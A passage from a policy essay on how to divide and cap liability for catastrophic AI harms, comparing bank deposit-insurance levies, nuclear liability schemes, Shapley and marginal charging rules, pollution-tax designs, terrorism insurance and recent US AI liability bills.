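The FDIC used a different rule after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. The government had protected all their depositors, including those with more than the insured $250,000, at an estimated cost of $16.3 billion. To recover the money, the FDIC charged banks in proportion to their uninsured deposits, exempting the first $5 billion. A little over 100 banking groups paid. They had not caused the failures, but they would have lost the most if nervous depositors had started withdrawing money from other banks. This is close to Keating's argument that people who benefit from an arrangement should pay for it.

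### Europe's fixed total

The euro area's Single Resolution Fund helps pay for winding up failing banks. Banks built it up between 2016 and 2023, when it reached its target of 1 per cent of insured deposits, or about €78 billion. Each year the authorities fixed the total to collect and divided it among the banks. A bank's share depended on its liabilities, excluding capital and insured deposits, multiplied by a risk factor between 0.8 and 1.5. The riskiest bank therefore paid less than twice as much as the safest bank of the same size, while in the American scheme the riskiest can pay nearly 17 times as much.

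The fixed total also changes the incentive to reduce risk, because each bank's charge depends on the risk of the others. Suppose two banks of equal size must pay €100 million between them. If the safer one has a risk factor of 0.8 and the riskier one 1.5, they pay about €35 million and €65 million. If the riskier bank lowers its factor to 0.8, each pays €50 million. The other bank then pays about €15 million more although its own risk has not changed, and the fund collects the same amount from a safer industry. Under the American schedule, the riskier bank's improvement would have reduced its own bill without changing the other bank's.

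A bank also could not check its own bill, because its share depended on confidential figures from all the other banks. The German bank Landesbank Baden-Württemberg challenged its charge for 2017. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the formula, including its reliance on confidential figures, but annulled the charge because the authorities had not explained it well enough. AI developers would be at least as protective of their figures, and a rule that based each developer's charge on a comparison with the others would probably lead to similar lawsuits.

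### The formula that nobody has finished

The United States has tried for more than fifteen years to write a risk-based formula for charging companies that sell reactors, parts, fuel and services abroad. Under an international treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, a country that has a serious nuclear accident must first provide about $460 million itself. If that isn't enough, the other member countries contribute. In Section 934 of the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, Congress decided that nuclear suppliers should cover whatever the United States owed, because the treaty protects them from unlimited liability in foreign courts. This rule excludes accidents that the Price-Anderson Act already covers.

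The treaty divides nine-tenths of the basic amount among countries according to their reactor capacity, and the rest mainly according to their shares of the United Nations budget. The proposed rule in the Federal Register (2014) calculates the American payment. The country's reactors had a thermal capacity of 307,000 megawatts, which at about $462 per megawatt came to $142 million. Its United Nations share would have added $13 million if all 30 countries with nuclear power had joined, for a total of about $155 million. With only six members, a cap in the treaty would have reduced the American payment to about $69 million.

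Dividing that sum among suppliers was much harder. The U.S. Code required the Energy Department to write a "risk-informed assessment formula" within three years of December 2007 and set it again every five years. The department asked for comments in 2010 and published two possible formulas in 2014. One was based on what a company had exported, with items that were more likely to lead to a claim after an accident counting double. The other was based on the part of the nuclear industry a company had supplied. Both excluded small suppliers and limited what any one company would owe, and companies could spread their payments over five years.

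The department also had to decide which company in a supply chain should pay. A valve maker may not know whether its valves end up in a foreign reactor. The proposal therefore charged only the "final" supplier, the company that obtained the export licence, and left it to recover part of the cost from its own suppliers by contract. The contractors' group CIGNL (2015) objected to the department's assumption that only about 25 American suppliers should be liable. If 25 suppliers had divided $155 million, they would have paid an average of about $6 million each.

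The Department of Energy's *Section 934 Report* (2018) lists many other complaints. Companies said that the technical basis for ranking goods by risk was weak, that they could not predict what they would owe, and that the reporting duties were too heavy. Some objected to using the value of exports because the law does not list value as a risk factor. Others wanted the formula to take account of revenue. Companies broadly supported a limit on each supplier's payment, but the department noted that this would raise other suppliers' payments, since the law requires suppliers to cover the whole American contribution. Some companies wanted Congress to drop the charge on suppliers altogether, and pointed out that other member countries do not charge theirs.

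The Department of Energy told Congress that the law needed no amendment. It suspended its plan to collect data from companies and promised a revised proposal. In February 2025, more than fourteen years after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service still described the formula as under development, and by May the department had listed no further step on its page for the rule. The suppliers were arguing over a payment that may never fall due and would cost most of them a few million dollars. A formula for AI developers would divide billions, with less evidence about risk.

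### Three developers in a race

The suppliers' dispute was partly about evidence, but a regulator with perfect evidence would still have to choose a principle for dividing the charge. Suppose there are three identical AI developers whose mistakes could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A developer working alone can be careful, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent. If two compete, each hurries, and the chance rises to 0.4 per cent. With three it is 0.9 per cent. The expected harm is therefore $1 billion a year with one developer, $4 billion with two and $9 billion with three.

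A regulator could charge each developer for the danger it would pose if the others did not exist. This standalone charge is $1 billion per developer, so the three together pay $3 billion for $9 billion of expected harm, and nobody pays for the remaining $6 billion, which comes from the race between them.

Alternatively, each developer could pay its marginal contribution, the amount by which expected harm would fall if it left and the others stayed. That is $9 billion minus $4 billion, or $5 billion. The three payments total $15 billion, more than the $9 billion of harm the developers are expected to cause, because the regulator charges each one as though it had joined last.

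The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed an average in 1953, as a way of dividing the gains from cooperation. His rule imagines the developers joining one at a time, charges each for what it adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. Here the first to arrive adds $1 billion, the next $3 billion and the last $5 billion. Three developers can arrive in six orders, and each developer comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two. The average is therefore ($1 billion + $3 billion + $5 billion) ÷ 3, or $3 billion. In general, for a group *N* of *n* developers, developer *i* pays

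*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ [ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, *s* is the size of that group, and *v* is the expected harm from a group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Shapley showed that this is the only rule under which the payments add up to the total, identical members pay the same, a member that never adds anything pays nothing, and the charge for two separate risks equals the sum of the charges for each. Under it, the three developers together pay exactly $9 billion. All three rules give the same charges when no developer's danger depends on the others, as in the earlier example of six developers with separate risks.

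### When one developer is already enough

Now suppose that any one of the three would create the full 0.9 per cent risk alone, perhaps because terrorists need only one sufficiently capable model. The expected harm is then $9 billion a year whether there is one developer or three.

| Rule | Each pays in the race | Total in the race | Each pays if one is enough | Total if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
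| Standalone | $1 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion | $27 billion |
| Marginal | $5 billion | $15 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shapley | $3 billion | $9 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |

Marginal charges now raise nothing, because the danger would stay the same if any one developer left. A court would face the same problem with the two models that could each have helped the terrorists. Standalone charges collect three times the expected harm. The Shapley charge is $3 billion in both cases, since identical developers always split the total equally. It is therefore reliable for raising money, but developers get the same bill in two very different situations.

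Whether a developer stays in business under each kind of charge depends on what it earns. For simplicity, assume that a developer's yearly earnings before the charge equal what society gains from its being in business. If each developer in the race earns $4 billion, society is best off with two. They produce $8 billion at an expected cost of $4 billion, for a net gain of $4 billion. With one or three developers, the net gain would be $3 billion. Under marginal charges, one of the three leaves because it would have to pay $5 billion. The charge for each of the others then falls to $3 billion, and they stay. Under Shapley charges of $3 billion or standalone charges of $1 billion, all three stay, which is one more than is best for society.

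The same gap appears when a third developer considers entering the race. Its entry would add $5 billion of expected harm, but it would pay a Shapley charge of only $3 billion. The other two would pay the remaining $2 billion, because each of their charges would rise from $2 billion to $3 billion. They would therefore have a financial reason to keep the newcomer out, and doing so would be justified on these numbers.

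Marginal charges can fail badly where one developer is enough to create the full risk. If each of the three earns only $2 billion a year, society gains $6 billion and bears $9 billion of expected harm, so it would be better off with none of them. But each pays nothing and stays, because its departure alone would make nobody safer. Shapley charges solve this by charging each developer $3 billion a year, which is more than it earns, so one leaves. The other two then owe $4.5 billion each, and they leave as well.

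Shapley charges lead to a different error if one developer earns $10 billion and the other two still earn $2 billion each. All three should now stay, because the smaller two add $4 billion of value and no danger. But each would owe $3 billion, so the smaller two would leave and the largest would pay the whole $9 billion. Incumbents in this situation would welcome newcomers, since each newcomer would take over part of the existing bill.

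Marginal charges also give developers the strongest reason to take precautions. Suppose one developer in the race could spend $2 billion a year on a measure that lowered the expected harm from all three together from $9 billion to $6 billion but changed nothing when fewer were racing. Its marginal charge would fall by $3 billion, so it would take the measure. Its Shapley charge would fall by only $1 billion, because the three developers would share the reduction equally, so it would not take the measure. No rule can always divide the exact total and also give every developer the full benefit of its own precautions.

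A regulator could use marginal charges in a race and decide separately what to do with the extra money. Trout recommends spending the fees from his proposed insurance programme on safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their rivals benefit from it too. The government would add to developers' contributions under a formula that rewards projects with many supporters. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the sum to set its total funding. If one developer gave a project $9 million, the project would receive $9 million. If three developers gave $3 million each, it would receive $27 million, including $18 million from the government. Developers could cheat by secretly funding one another's projects, so the programme would need the same kind of checks that Trout proposes for the survey. Money spent on research would also be unavailable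 to compensate victims.

The larger practical difficulty is that regulators can observe only the industry that exists. To calculate Shapley charges for three developers, they need the expected harm from seven possible groups, and for ten developers they need it from 1,023. All but one of those groups leave out at least one existing developer, so the harm has to be estimated for a hypothetical industry. Marginal charges require only one such estimate per developer, for the industry without it, but these are also guesses.

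### Charging everyone for the last unit of damage

Environmental economists faced a version of this problem with farm pollution. When fertilizer washes off many farms into the same lake, officials can measure the total but can't tell how much came from each farm. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988), Kathleen Segerson proposed charging every farm according to the total pollution in the lake.

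Under Segerson's scheme for farms that pollute a shared lake, the regulator sets a cut-off for total pollution. If pollution exceeds it, each farm pays a fixed rate for every unit of the excess, and possibly a fixed penalty as well. If pollution falls below it, each farm receives the same rate for every unit of the shortfall. The rate equals the damage that one more unit does to the lake, and every farm pays all of it. If a unit does $10 of damage and ten farms share the lake, dividing the damage equally would charge each farm $1. A farm that could prevent the unit for $5 would then have no reason to do so. Under Segerson's scheme the farm would save $10, so it would prevent the unit. The farms can choose their own methods, and the regulator doesn't have to inspect them.

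In the earlier example, each of ten firms can spend $100 million to halve an expected harm of $500 million a year. If all of them take the precaution, the industry's expected harm is $2.5 billion, and with the cut-off set at that level, no firm pays anything. If one firm skips the precaution, the total rises to $2.75 billion and each of the ten firms owes the full $250 million excess. Skipping the precaution adds $250 million to a firm's own bill however many of the others are careful, so the firm would do better to spend the $100 million. Under an equal split of the excess, its bill would rise by only $25 million.

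With that cut-off, careful firms pay nothing for the risk that remains, so too many firms might enter the business. The regulator can correct this by lowering the cut-off to $2.25 billion. When everyone is careful, each firm then owes $250 million, which equals the harm it is still expected to cause, and the ten payments add up to the industry's total expected harm of $2.5 billion. Any firm that skips the precaution still raises its bill by $250 million. The regulator would have to reset the cut-off whenever a firm joined or left, but it would not need to know which firm was careless.

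The nine careful firms have good reason to dislike this, because if the tenth is careless, each of them pays an extra $250 million, ten times what equal sharing would add to its bill. The scheme is easier to defend when every firm is likely to respond to the charge, so that none stays careless for long. In laboratory experiments that the economist John Spraggon published in 2002, groups facing such charges came close to the target overall, but many of their members did too much or too little. A milder version operates in Florida, where farms in part of the Everglades pay a per-acre tax that falls if the whole area cuts its phosphorus runoff by more than 25 per cent.

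The main difficulty in applying Segerson's scheme to AI is that nobody can measure the risk directly. When one farm changes its methods, officials can detect the effect on a lake's pollution by sampling the water. The AI industry's chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be estimated through something like Trout's survey of experts. A firm's precaution would reduce its charge only if the experts learned of it and changed their answers, and the effect of a change by one firm among ten might be too small to distinguish from random variation. A regulator could instead use the number of serious incidents in the industry each year, but every firm would then lose money when any of them reported one. Segerson's scheme would work better for a narrower danger that officials can measure repeatedly, such as how often several companies' public models give useful help to someone posing as a terrorist.

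### Compute, parameters and revenue as substitutes for risk

Regulators who cannot estimate the risk each developer poses will probably use something they can count. Friedman suggests that a formula for the shares in his industry pool could use computing power, the number of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) and revenue from AI products. He compares this to the FDIC's method, but all three of his measures describe a developer's size, whereas the FDIC multiplies size by a rate that depends on inspections and the bank's finances.

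The measures can also give conflicting results. The table shows three invented developers that must pay $9 billion between them. A sells access to a large model, B is a smaller rival, and C is an open-weight developer, which lets anyone download and run its model for free.

| Developer | Share of compute | Share of parameters | Share of revenue | Charge by compute | Charge by parameters | Charge by revenue |
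|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 70% | $4.5 billion | $2.25 billion | $6.3 billion |
| B | 30% | 25% | 30% | $2.7 billion | $2.25 billion | $2.7 billion |
| C | 20% | 50% | 0% | $1.8 billion | $4.5 billion | Nothing |

Averaging the three measures would give C a bill of $2.1 billion, but there is no evidence that this figure is closer to the danger C actually poses than any of the others.

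The number of parameters is probably the weakest measure. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about as much compute as it had used for an older model, Gopher, with 280 billion. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on far more text, and it did better on most tests, but a charge per parameter would have been four times higher for Gopher. Friedman warns that a safety rule based on a fixed number of parameters could soon miss dangerous models, as new designs reach the same abilities at a smaller size. His formula would have the same weakness. Developers could also reduce their bills by training smaller models for longer.

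Compute is a better measure because it is hard to train a leading model without a lot of it, and because data centre owners keep records. Trout's adjustment for more efficient training methods would help the measure keep up with progress, although the government would have to estimate that efficiency from methods that developers keep secret. Models can also improve after the main training run in ways that add little to the training total. A small model can learn from the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and a model can solve harder problems if it gets more computing time when people use it.

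A charge on compute would also give developers a reason to split one run into several, stop just below the threshold, or move a run abroad. The law can address splitting by adding the pieces together, as the oil treaty does with related companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), which requires large developers to publish their safety practices, already counts the compute used to modify a model along with the compute used to train it. It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used for safety work. Including it would make developers pay more for making their models safer, but excluding it would lead them to describe as much of their work as they can as safety research.

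If the charge is based on revenue, the companies that owe the most can usually pay. Revenue also increases with the number of people using a model, which matters for harms such as mass fraud. But a young company can spend years and billions of dollars building a dangerous system before it has much to sell. A conglomerate could also hide its AI revenue by including the model in the price of a phone or an office subscription. An independent developer with a single product could not do this, so it would pay more for the same danger.

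Small developers would do best if the charge were divided by revenue, and often if it were divided by compute, but badly if it were divided equally. Suppose a leading developer alone creates the whole 0.9 per cent risk of a catastrophe, and two small ones each have only a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one, in ways the leader's model already makes possible. An equal split would charge the small developers $3 billion each, though their standalone charges would be $1 billion each and their marginal charges zero. The Shapley rule splits the $1 billion charge for the risk all three share equally among them and charges the rest to the leader, so each small developer owes about $333 million and the leader about $8.3 billion. Even this might put a small developer out of business when it had made nobody less safe, which is an argument for exempting developers whose models add nothing to what larger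 developers' models can already do.

Open-weight developers are the hardest case for any of these measures. Anyone can download their models, remove the safeguards and run them without supervision, and the developer cannot take the models back. A charge on revenue would miss all of this use. How much danger a release adds depends heavily on what people can already download. The first open model that can help someone make a pathogen may add a great deal, while a similar one released a month later adds almost nothing. Under marginal charges, neither developer would owe anything once both models were available. A regulator could avoid this by charging each developer for the danger its model added on the day of its release. That would give developers a reason not to go first, but it would also reward those that waited for someone else to do so.

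Someone also has to pay for models that other people have modified. Under the Energy Department's approach to nuclear exports, the last company in the chain would pay and could then recover money from its suppliers. That works when they have a contract, but a person who downloads an open model has no contract requiring its developer to share the cost, and may be a student with a few thousand dollars. Charging the original developer for everything others do with its model would make someone with money pay, but it could end the free release of models that many researchers and small companies depend on.

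The banking schemes suggest a workable compromise, in which each developer's bill depends on its compute and on a rate decided by inspectors. To give developers a reason to be careful, the rate would have to vary widely, as it does for American banks. The smallest developers could pay a flat fee, as small banks in Europe did, starting at €1,000 a year. If the government had fixed the total in advance, the larger developers would have to make up the shortfall. With a fixed schedule of rates, their bills would stay the same and the fund would be smaller.

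## Capping liability and deciding who pays above the cap

The law often caps the total liability to be divided. American reactor owners owe nothing beyond their insurance and the industry pledge, and a shipowner's limit depends on the size of the ship. Losses above the cap fall on the victims unless the state pays them, so a legislature that sets a cap also decides who bears the rest, even if it leaves that out of the law.

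### What a cap does to care and to victims

Congress capped nuclear liability because power companies feared ruin from a single accident, and the NRC still describes the cap as a way to encourage private investment. According to Tran, the government did not want unlimited liability either, because it would have been using public money to cover private profits. Trout would cap AI developers' liability partly to make the risk insurable and partly to keep premiums affordable for a technology that may benefit the public.

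The argument that liability caps attract investment is stronger than the argument that they make insurance available. A policy has its own limit, so an insurer that sells $500 million of cover will pay about that much whether or not the law caps its customer's liability. The cap mainly protects the customer's shareholders and lenders from whatever the policy leaves unpaid. Insurers gain more from rules that channel claims to one company, because these stop a single accident from triggering several policies.

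The usual objection to a cap is moral hazard. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a firm can lose. If the cap is well above what the firm could pay, and the firm must insure up to it, more money is at stake than with no cap and no insurance. The table tests this on the $50 billion firm from earlier sections. That firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm and could halve that chance for $100 million a year. The table assumes that the insurer charges the expected cost of claims and halves the premium if the firm takes the precaution.

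| Rule | Victims receive after the catastrophe | Firm's yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $50 billion | $25 million |
| Cap of $20 billion, no insurance | $20 billion | $10 million |
| Cap of $150 billion, insurance up to the cap | $150 billion | $75 million |
| Insurance of $150 billion, no cap | $200 billion | $100 million |

Trout is right that a high cap with compulsory insurance is better than the present position. But the same insurance without a cap would give the firm more reason to take care and victims more compensation, because the firm would also lose its own $50 billion. A high cap is therefore worth having only if insurers or investors would stay away without one. A cap set at what insurers will sell today would be far worse. With a cap of $500 million, the precaution would save the firm $250,000 a year and victims would receive 0.1 per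 cent of their losses.

Supporters of the nuclear cap say that, in return, victims get money that is certain to be there and may arrive sooner than a court award. Once that money runs out, however, victims have few other sources of compensation. The Congressional Research Service points out that all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family with a contaminated house could not claim on its home insurance.

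### The challenge to the nuclear cap

In the 1970s Duke Power was building nuclear plants in North and South Carolina. Environmental groups, labour organizations and people living nearby sued, arguing that the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap, then $560 million, was unconstitutional. PastPaperHero's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Env't Study Grp., Inc* lists the harms they alleged from the plants' ordinary operation, including warmer lakes and releases of radiation. A federal trial court ruled for them, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Env. Study Group* (June 1978).

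No accident had happened, so the Court first had to decide whether the residents could sue. It held that they could, because the plants would affect the lakes straight away and Duke would probably not have finished them without the cap. The second finding also helped to defeat the residents' challenge. If the industry depended on the cap, Congress had a rational reason to enact it, and economic legislation needs little more than that to be constitutional.

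The trial court had also found that the $560 million cap bore no rational relation to the damage a meltdown could do. The justices answered that Congress had thought an accident that large very unlikely and had promised to act if one happened. They responded to the complaint that a cap encourages carelessness by saying that it left the licensing rules unchanged and that an operator would still lose its own plant and perhaps go bankrupt.

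Finally, the residents argued that the Act took away their right to sue for full damages and gave them too little in return. The Court doubted that the Constitution required Congress to give them anything, but thought the exchange fair. Victims gained an assured fund and no longer had to prove fault, whereas without the Act they might win a judgment that a bankrupt utility could not pay in full.

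The comparison with a bankrupt utility is a good argument for compulsory cover and the waiver of defences, but a weaker one for the cap, since Congress could have required the first two without limiting liability. The ruling also relies on a promise that no victim could enforce, because one Congress cannot make a later one spend money.

### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it gives owners protection they would otherwise have to buy. The yearly value of that protection is the probability, in a given year, of an accident with losses above the cap, multiplied by the average amount above it. Owners get this benefit whether taxpayers or victims bear the excess.

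In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $60 million a year for each reactor under the pre-1982 rules, and about $22 million after the 1988 amendments raised the industry's pledge. They extrapolated from the premiums that insurers charged for the first layer of cover to losses far beyond it. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million under the later rules. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the figure at about $600,000, which it considered less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant.

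These amounts are in dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of the more than thirtyfold difference. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time, $22 million a year comes to about $2.80 per megawatt-hour, and $600,000 a year comes to about 8 cents. Only the larger amount would matter to a company choosing between a reactor and a gas plant.

Extrapolating from premiums is hard because the premium for the first few hundred million dollars of cover mostly reflects the risk of small accidents. It may overstate even that risk, since the nuclear insurers later refund much of the premium.

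A rougher calculation shows how much the subsidy depends on the unknown share of core-damage accidents that are as bad as Fukushima. Arceneaux and colleagues' 5 per cent chance of core damage over ten years, spread over 95 reactors, is about 1 in 19,000 a year for each. If every such accident did $90 billion of damage, as Fukushima did, about $74 billion would lie above the American limit for one reactor, and the subsidy would be $3.9 million a year for each reactor. But the Three Mile Island accident damaged a core and cost the insurers only $71 million. If one core-damage accident in ten were as bad as Fukushima, the subsidy would be about $390,000. The first figure is above the 1998 estimate, and the second is below the 2008 one.

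*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net revenue. This is weak evidence about the size of the subsidy, because anyone who charges for cover against a very rare event will show a profit until the event happens.

### Fukushima and the bill above the limit

Japanese law made Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, liable without fault and without limit, but required only ¥120 billion of cover for the site, about $1.5 billion at the 2011 exchange rate. The state provided that cover because private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis. The law excused operators from damage due to an exceptional natural disaster, but the government did not accept that the tsunami qualified. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damage to the public at more than $90 billion, about sixty times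 the required cover.

Tepco could not pay, and the government did not want it to collapse while it was compensating victims and managing the wrecked reactors. In 2011 parliament created a public corporation that passes money from government bonds to Tepco for compensation. Tepco and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the money through yearly contributions. In 2012 the state bought ¥1 trillion of Tepco's shares and took control of the company. Since 2020 part of the cost has been included in the charge for using the electricity network, so households that buy their power from other companies pay as well.

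Victims did better than they would have under a low cap, because the state lent against the industry's future income. Tepco did not bear the whole cost, even though its liability was unlimited. The other utilities joined something like an industry pool, but parliament wrote the rules after the accident, so the prospect of sharing the cost could not have given them a reason to monitor Tepco beforehand.

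The Congressional Research Service calculates that American law would provide up to $47.8 billion if three reactors at one site released radiation together. This is made up of the site's $500 million of insurance and $15.8 billion from the industry for each reactor. If the damage were $90 billion, about $42 billion would be uncovered, and victims who shared the money equally would receive 53 per cent of their losses. The industry's payments would be limited to $2.3 billion a year, so collecting its $47 billion would take about 20 years, or about seven if the yearly limit applied to each reactor's accident separately.

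For large commercial reactors, the Act contains only a promise that Congress will consider payments above the limit. Any such payment would need Congress's approval under special procedures, and the Act does not say where the money would come from. Some AI proposals, including *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and a September 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, overlook this and describe the government as a third layer of the nuclear scheme.

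The government covers all the liability of the contractors that run the Energy Department's own nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion an accident. Since those contractors would pay none of the damages, the law lets the department fine them for breaking safety rules, and their staff and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. A non-profit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fees under the contract. A state that takes over a company's liability can therefore use penalties to restore some of the company's lost incentive to prevent accidents, if it has inspectors who can find the violations.

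### Terrorism insurance and the surcharge afterwards

Insurers and reinsurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to bring them back. The Act requires insurers to offer the cover to commercial customers. The government promises to pay part of the claims and charges nothing in advance for doing so.

The programme begins to pay when the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's losses pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays claims up to a deductible of 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. Above that, the government pays 80 per cent and the insurer 20 per cent. If losses pass $100 billion in a year, neither has to pay the excess.

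The Treasury must then recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial property and casualty policies across the country. If the losses insurers bear themselves total less than an industry threshold, the Treasury collects 140 per cent of the shortfall. For a small attack, the calculation uses the total loss instead of the threshold. The table assumes a threshold of $50 billion and deductibles of $10 billion and $30 billion for the insurers affected.

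| | $30 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| Government pays | $16 billion | $56 billion |
| Treasury must collect from policyholders | $22.4 billion | $8.4 billion |

Businesses therefore repay more than the whole federal share of the smaller attack. Taxpayers could be left with most of the larger one, because the Treasury can choose whether to recover the remaining $50 billion.

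The surcharge raises money but does little for safety, because a business pays it whether or not its building was well protected. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the programme as, in practice, a subsidy and cites evidence that it has produced moral hazard. An American-style surcharge for AI would be even odder, since shops and factories would be paying for a developer's failure. Britain set up its scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after an IRA bombing campaign had driven reinsurers out of the market. Its member insurers pay premiums into a common fund, and the state lends money only if the fund runs out.

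For years, the American government has required insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. This part of its programme may be worth copying before any attack or AI disaster. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would show which insurers would suffer losses from the same event, but not how likely that event is.

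### Proposals for a federal backstop for AI

Pressure for a state guarantee comes partly from the insurance market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and that OpenAI can get only about $300 million of cover. Insurers that specialize in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and some industry officials have asked for a government backstop, according to the Hindustan Times.

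Price-Anderson is the usual model, but the proposals differ in what they would cover. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes such cover, with its own pricing model and oversight. Its examples are autonomous vehicles and tools that assess risk in health care. Most accidents involving these would be small enough for ordinary insurers to cover once they had some claims to study.

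*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025), a working paper not yet peer reviewed, proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for extreme cases. Insurers would make good safety practice a condition of cover, and the government would not have to license models based on predictions about them. Unlike the nuclear industry's pool, which exists for the largest accidents, this one would leave catastrophes to the federal layer, so developers would have less reason to worry about one another's worst failures.

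Gregory Allen's CSIS plan puts industry money first. It cites figures from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* of about $500 million in private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with federal money above both. Allen wants Congress to prepare the federal backstop but delay it until a national database of AI incidents has produced some evidence on losses. He also wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. Clear definitions could help avoid disputes like the one between Merck and its insurers, who spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack. They settled that dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, only in 2024. Fathom, a non-profit, funded the research for the CSIS report, which also recommends licensed private verifiers, an idea Fathom developed.

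Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026) doubt that anything of the kind is necessary. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about faulty chatbots, but cyber insurance is weaker evidence about a $500 billion catastrophe, because cyber insurers have never had to pay for one.

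Allen answers that if the optimists are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. That overlooks how it might weaken developers' incentive to take precautions in the meantime. Suppose that the six $50 billion developers share a $30 billion pool equally above $500 million of insurance, that a cap protects them beyond that, and that the state pays the rest without charge. In a $500 billion catastrophe the state would pay 94 per cent, although the developers' shareholders would keep the profits. The responsible firm would lose its $5 billion share of the pool instead of everything it owned. Even if its insurance premium followed the risk exactly, the $100 million precaution would save it less than $3 million a year, compared with $25 million under ordinary liability.

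The state could change this result by charging for its backstop, which in this example has an expected cost of about $470 million a year for each developer. If the state charged that much and halved the fee for a firm that took the precaution, the firm would save about $235 million a year, so it would take the precaution. In his paper on uninsurable AI risks, Trout prefers that the state cover developers directly instead of reinsuring their insurers, because the company that controls the danger then pays the fee. The fee would still depend on an estimate of the probability, and a state that wants to help its AI industry has a reason to estimate low.

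The best argument for a backstop is that the public will probably pay anyway. Few governments would leave millions of victims with nothing because a developer had gone bankrupt, and Japan's did not. If the state makes the promise beforehand, it can ask for something in return, such as a fee, inspections or incident reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that the state could help insurers set prices by assessing whether models help people make weapons or attack computer systems, which private evaluators could not do. A promise made on those terms is better for the public than an unspoken one, but a free promise is worse, because developers can rely on it more confidently.

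Developers could also cover more of the risk themselves. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues for a mutual insurer that would use members' money to enforce standards, review incidents and pay for safety research. A mutual could not pay for the largest catastrophes either, but it would raise the level of losses at which public money was needed.

### Bills that rely on lawsuits

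The Trump administration has chosen to rely on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks say existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October 2026 the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but did not specify the consequences if they failed to do so. Legal experts told Eastland that current law may be too weak for this approach. Courts have hardly begun to decide how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the blame between the company that built an AI agent and the customer who deployed it.

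Members of Congress have mostly responded by trying to make lawsuits easier. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* (October 2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products so that people could sue over defects. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026, which would go further, with strict liability for some claims and joint liability where a developer and a business using its system both contributed to the harm.

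Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, published on 7 October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That would help people who are injured by an AI agent and have no contract with anyone involved, but their chances of being paid would still depend on the developer's assets. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed criminal as well as civil liability for developers that fail to put reasonable safeguards on agents they know can hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The threat of prison can influence executives even if their company couldn't pay the damages.

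Other proposals focus on prevention. In September, senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to avoid harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would let the government, with a judge's approval, block a model that posed an immediate danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported the draft on 16 October, when Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would sort models into hazard levels, as the government does with nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside the companies.

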